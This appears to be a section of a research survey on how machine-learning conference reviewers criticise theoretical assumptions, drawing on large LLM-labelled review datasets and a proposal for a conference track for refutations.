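*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) collects over 74,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. For a sample of 4,000 papers, GPT-4o labelled every weakness that reviewers mentioned. Its labels agreed with human ones 84% of the time on a small validation set. The methodology labels include "Incorrect or unrealistic assumptions" and weak theoretical justification.

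According to Kargaran and colleagues, reviewers complain most often about novelty and experiments rather than assumptions. On novelty, reviewers most often mention overlap with earlier work, a lack of originality and an unclear contribution. On experiments, they mention weak baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) and missing details. Papers with low scores also attract complaints about unclear writing and poorly described algorithms.

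Kargaran and colleagues also tested which types of weakness best predict a reviewer's first score. The average weight was 0.47 for novelty, 0.32 for experiments and 0.23 for methodology, which includes assumptions. These weights measure how strongly each type is linked to scores, not how often reviewers raise it, and the predictions were only moderately accurate. The labels are also loose, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose a listed category even if the connection was as weak as 1%.

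Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, gathered about 40,000 pairs of a criticism and the authors' reply to train a language model to write more useful reviews. The pairs came from 15,819 papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and the language-processing conference EMNLP. GPT-5.4 split the reviews into single criticisms and matched them to the replies. A language model also proposed categories for the criticisms, which people then merged and revised. Three people independently labelled 100 criticisms with the 17 final categories and agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

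Their scheme is the most useful for theory because it separates three complaints that other studies tend to combine: a paper may lack theoretical justification, its assumptions may be too strong or fail in practice, or its experiments may not match its theory. However, the papers date from 2021 to 2023, so they don't include Transfer Q* or Collab.

The largest study, *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), covers about 411,000 reviews of 114,000 papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, as well as reviews from scientific journals. GPT-6 Luna listed each distinct problem a reviewer raised and assigned it to one of 17 categories, including one for assumptions and another for theory or correctness. Luna found 94% of the weaknesses that experts had marked in 60 NeurIPS reviews, but this check did not test whether it chose the right categories.

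Gusev reports how the shares of some categories changed at ICLR:

| Type of criticism | Share in 2020–2022 | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 24% | 10% |
| Scope of experiments | 13% | 18% |
| Statistical rigour | 2% | 7% |
| Typos and formatting | 6% | 1% |

These four categories make up 36% of the criticisms in 2027. The other 13, including assumptions, novelty and baselines, share the remaining 64%.

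None of the three studies includes in its text a figure for how often reviewers object to assumptions, so the rate can't be compared with those for clarity or experiments. Even if such objections were a low share overall, they could still be common for papers with theorems, because most machine-learning papers have none.

Two other studies use broader categories. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-235B to label individual points in reviews of over 16,000 NeurIPS and ICLR papers. The largest groups of points were about experiments and soundness, and an objection to an assumption would presumably count as soundness. The dataset leaves out papers whose reviewers' scores differed widely, which may remove some of the sharpest disputes about theory.

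Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers with reviews by three language models. They automatically grouped the weaknesses named in the reviews by meaning and interpreted the groups themselves. Weak theoretical analysis was one of the 14 themes. Complaints about missing baselines were more common in the language models' reviews, and complaints about computing costs in the human reviews.

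### One assumption under several labels

Even an exact share for "assumptions" would be hard to interpret, because objections to the same premise can fall into different categories. Transfer Q*, for example, assumes that the baseline model is optimal for the target reward. One reviewer might write that nobody has such a model, another might point out that the experiments use one baseline with three different rewards, and a third might ask which reward the baseline is supposed to be optimal for. Under the scheme of Ma and colleagues, the first comment is about an unjustified assumption, the second about a mismatch between theory and practice, and the third about an unclear problem definition.

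Gusev's method has a similar difficulty. Luna is instructed to count "the assumption is too strong, so the bound is loose" as a single criticism and must file it under either assumptions or theory, though either would be reasonable.

The label also covers assumptions of very different importance. Another example in the same instructions is a complaint that a theorem unrealistically assumes bounded gradients. The convergence proof for controlled decoding also makes this assumption, which is a technical condition on the training loss that a better proof might not need. But no proof technique will provide an exact value function for human preferences. Anyone counting which oracle assumption is questioned most often would have to read the criticisms to separate the two kinds.

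### Reviews of the papers audited here

Public reviews of the papers would be better evidence. A sensible rule would be to include every public review of Transfer Q*, Collab, SITAlign and the best-of-N papers, and to record the assumption questioned, the authors' reply and any change in the final version. No reviews have been read under this rule, so there is no basis for listing or ranking objections to these papers, although reviewers may still have raised some.

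The conferences' decisions are weak evidence of which assumptions reviewers objected to. NeurIPS accepted *Transfer Q Star* as a poster in 2024, and ICLR accepted *Collab*, by Chakraborty and colleagues, as a poster in 2025. No objection prevented acceptance, but reviewers may still have questioned the theorems and recommended the papers for their experiments.

Transfer Q* criticises earlier decoding methods in its abstract for relying on "oracle access to an optimal Q-function", which is often unavailable in practice. Reviewers therefore had a reason to ask whether the optimal baseline in the paper's own theorem is any easier to obtain.

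Researchers also object to one another's assumptions in their papers. Chen and colleagues, for example, criticised earlier sample-size bounds for depending on unknown optimal parameters, and *Best-of-Tails* criticised earlier work for relying on the coverage coefficient. Such objections are easy to find but unrepresentative, because researchers usually criticise an assumption when they have a method that avoids it. Assumptions that nobody knows how to avoid are likely to receive less attention.

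A researcher could now do a proper count with fairly little work. Gusev has released the reviews, the extracted criticisms and their categories for ICLR papers since 2020 and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. The researcher could select the papers that prove a bound for an alignment method, then read every criticism filed under assumptions or theory. OpenReview also has the authors' replies and earlier versions of each paper, which would show whether a stated assumption changed. But it displays only the final text of a review, so the count would miss any objection that a reviewer deleted after a good reply.

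The sample would have to be fairly large. If reviewers questioned an exact value function in 20% of papers and an optimal baseline in 10%, it would take about 200 papers to detect the difference reliably, using the usual 5% significance and 80% power. The few papers named above could provide useful examples, but they are too few to rank the assumptions by how often reviewers question them.

### Objections that a reply cannot settle

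When reviewers object that a guarantee assumes access to the true reward, authors can state the assumption more clearly, narrow the claim, add an error term to the theorem, or test what happens when the assumption fails. They cannot simply supply the true reward, the way they can often run another experiment to answer a complaint about baselines.

This difference can bias a dataset built from successful replies. Ma and colleagues made a separate test set of 1,000 criticisms that people selected from 2,000 candidates. They kept a criticism only if the paper's authors answered it with a concrete revision and no later comment showed that the problem remained. A criticism of an assumption could qualify if the authors clarified the assumption, but not if they only defended it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the test set mostly excludes fundamental conceptual disagreements. A reviewer who insists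 that nobody has an optimally aligned baseline could easily end up in one.

In the ICLR 2025 data of Kargaran and colleagues, 75% of reviewers' scores stayed the same after the authors replied, 23% rose and about 1% fell. Scores rose more often when authors backed their replies with evidence, and less often when they defended themselves in general terms. Kargaran and colleagues warn that these are correlations. The labels for the replies also came from GPT-4o.

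Authors might answer an objection to an oracle assumption with an experiment that uses a baseline trained on the wrong reward, such as the synthetic test in the Transfer Q* paper. This could justifiably persuade a reviewer that the method is useful, and the reviewer might raise the score. But the theorem would still apply only to an optimal baseline, so a higher score after a reply doesn't show that the objection to the proof has been resolved.

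### What reviewers tend to miss

Whether anybody questions an assumption depends heavily on who reviews the paper. Gusev measured how many problems two reviewers of the same paper both listed, as a share of the shorter list. At ICLR in 2026, the average was 12.0%. If three or four reviewers don't object to an assumption, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is reasonable.

The overlap rose to 21.3% in 2027. Reviewers may have been converging on the most important problems, which would be good, but they also found fewer problems in total. Three reviewers together raised 19.0 distinct problems per paper, down from 19.9, and the third contributed 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12.

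Language models may be part of the reason. A detector flagged 63% of the 2027 reviews as written or edited by a language model, up from 45% in 2026. In those two years, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Similar wording explains little of this, since having a language model rewrite human reviews raised the overlap by less than one point. But the flags are uncertain, since another detector flagged only 17% of the 2027 reviews. Overlap also rose among reviews that the main detector didn't flag.

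It is unclear how reviewers' use of language models affects the scrutiny of proofs. If reviewers rely on similar models, they may all overlook the same assumption. But Ghosh and colleagues, whom Gusev cites, found that language models take more than half of their criticisms from the appendix. Long proofs are usually there, so a model may read a lemma that a hurried reviewer would skip.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that time also limits reviewers, since even a diligent reviewer has only a few weeks, and finding and demonstrating a deep flaw usually takes much longer. They base this on their own experience and acknowledge that there is little peer-reviewed evidence on the subject. Their examples show that serious problems can get through review. *Privacy for Free*, on using condensed datasets to protect privacy, won an outstanding-paper award at ICML in 2022,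 but Carlini and colleagues later responded that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the result. The Transfer Q* bound has a related weakness, since it is informative only if the assumed baseline already solves most of the problem.

Another example is the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N (see the section on best-of-N). An influential 2020 OpenAI paper presented it as exact, and later studies relied on it, including Gao and colleagues' work on reward overoptimisation. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to check whether correcting the formula would change the earlier results.

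The error may be small in this case. The error bound of Beirami and colleagues implies that the formula is accurate to within 0.1 nats even at N = 60,000, the largest N that Gao and colleagues used, as long as no response has a probability above about one in 72 billion. A 50-token response with an average probability of 0.61 per token is at that limit. Prompts with short or predictable answers would still need checking.

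### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that machine-learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish peer-reviewed criticism of earlier papers, including their own. The large conferences generally cannot attach a correction to a published paper or force its withdrawal. Critics can write blog posts or comments on OpenReview, but these attract less attention and nobody independently checks them. A separate track would also give critics more time than the original reviewers had.

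They chose the name because a paper can be reproducible and technically correct while the story around it is misleading. Many problems with oracle assumptions are of this kind. A theorem about r̂ may have a correct proof, and repeating the experiments would not reveal that readers have mistaken it for a theorem about human preferences. A critique could add the missing error terms, calculate the bound for realistic values and show how much of the guarantee still holds.

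Schaeffer and colleagues give model collapse as an example of a conclusion that depends on an unrealistic assumption. Several papers, one of them in *Nature*, predicted that generative models would quickly deteriorate as they trained on the output of earlier models. These papers assumed that each new model trains only on text or images from the previous one. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to throwing away the internet and training GPT-5 only on the output of GPT-4. They accept that the conclusion follows from the assumption. But when other researchers trained models on a mixture of real and generated data, quality declined little or not at all.

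The example is not neutral, because Gerstgrasser, Kazdan and Donoho helped write both the proposal and some of those rebuttals. Whether the mixture is realistic also depends on how much real data future developers keep and can identify. A refutation can therefore rest on a debatable assumption too, and it needs review as much as the original paper does. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest involving the criticised authors in that review.
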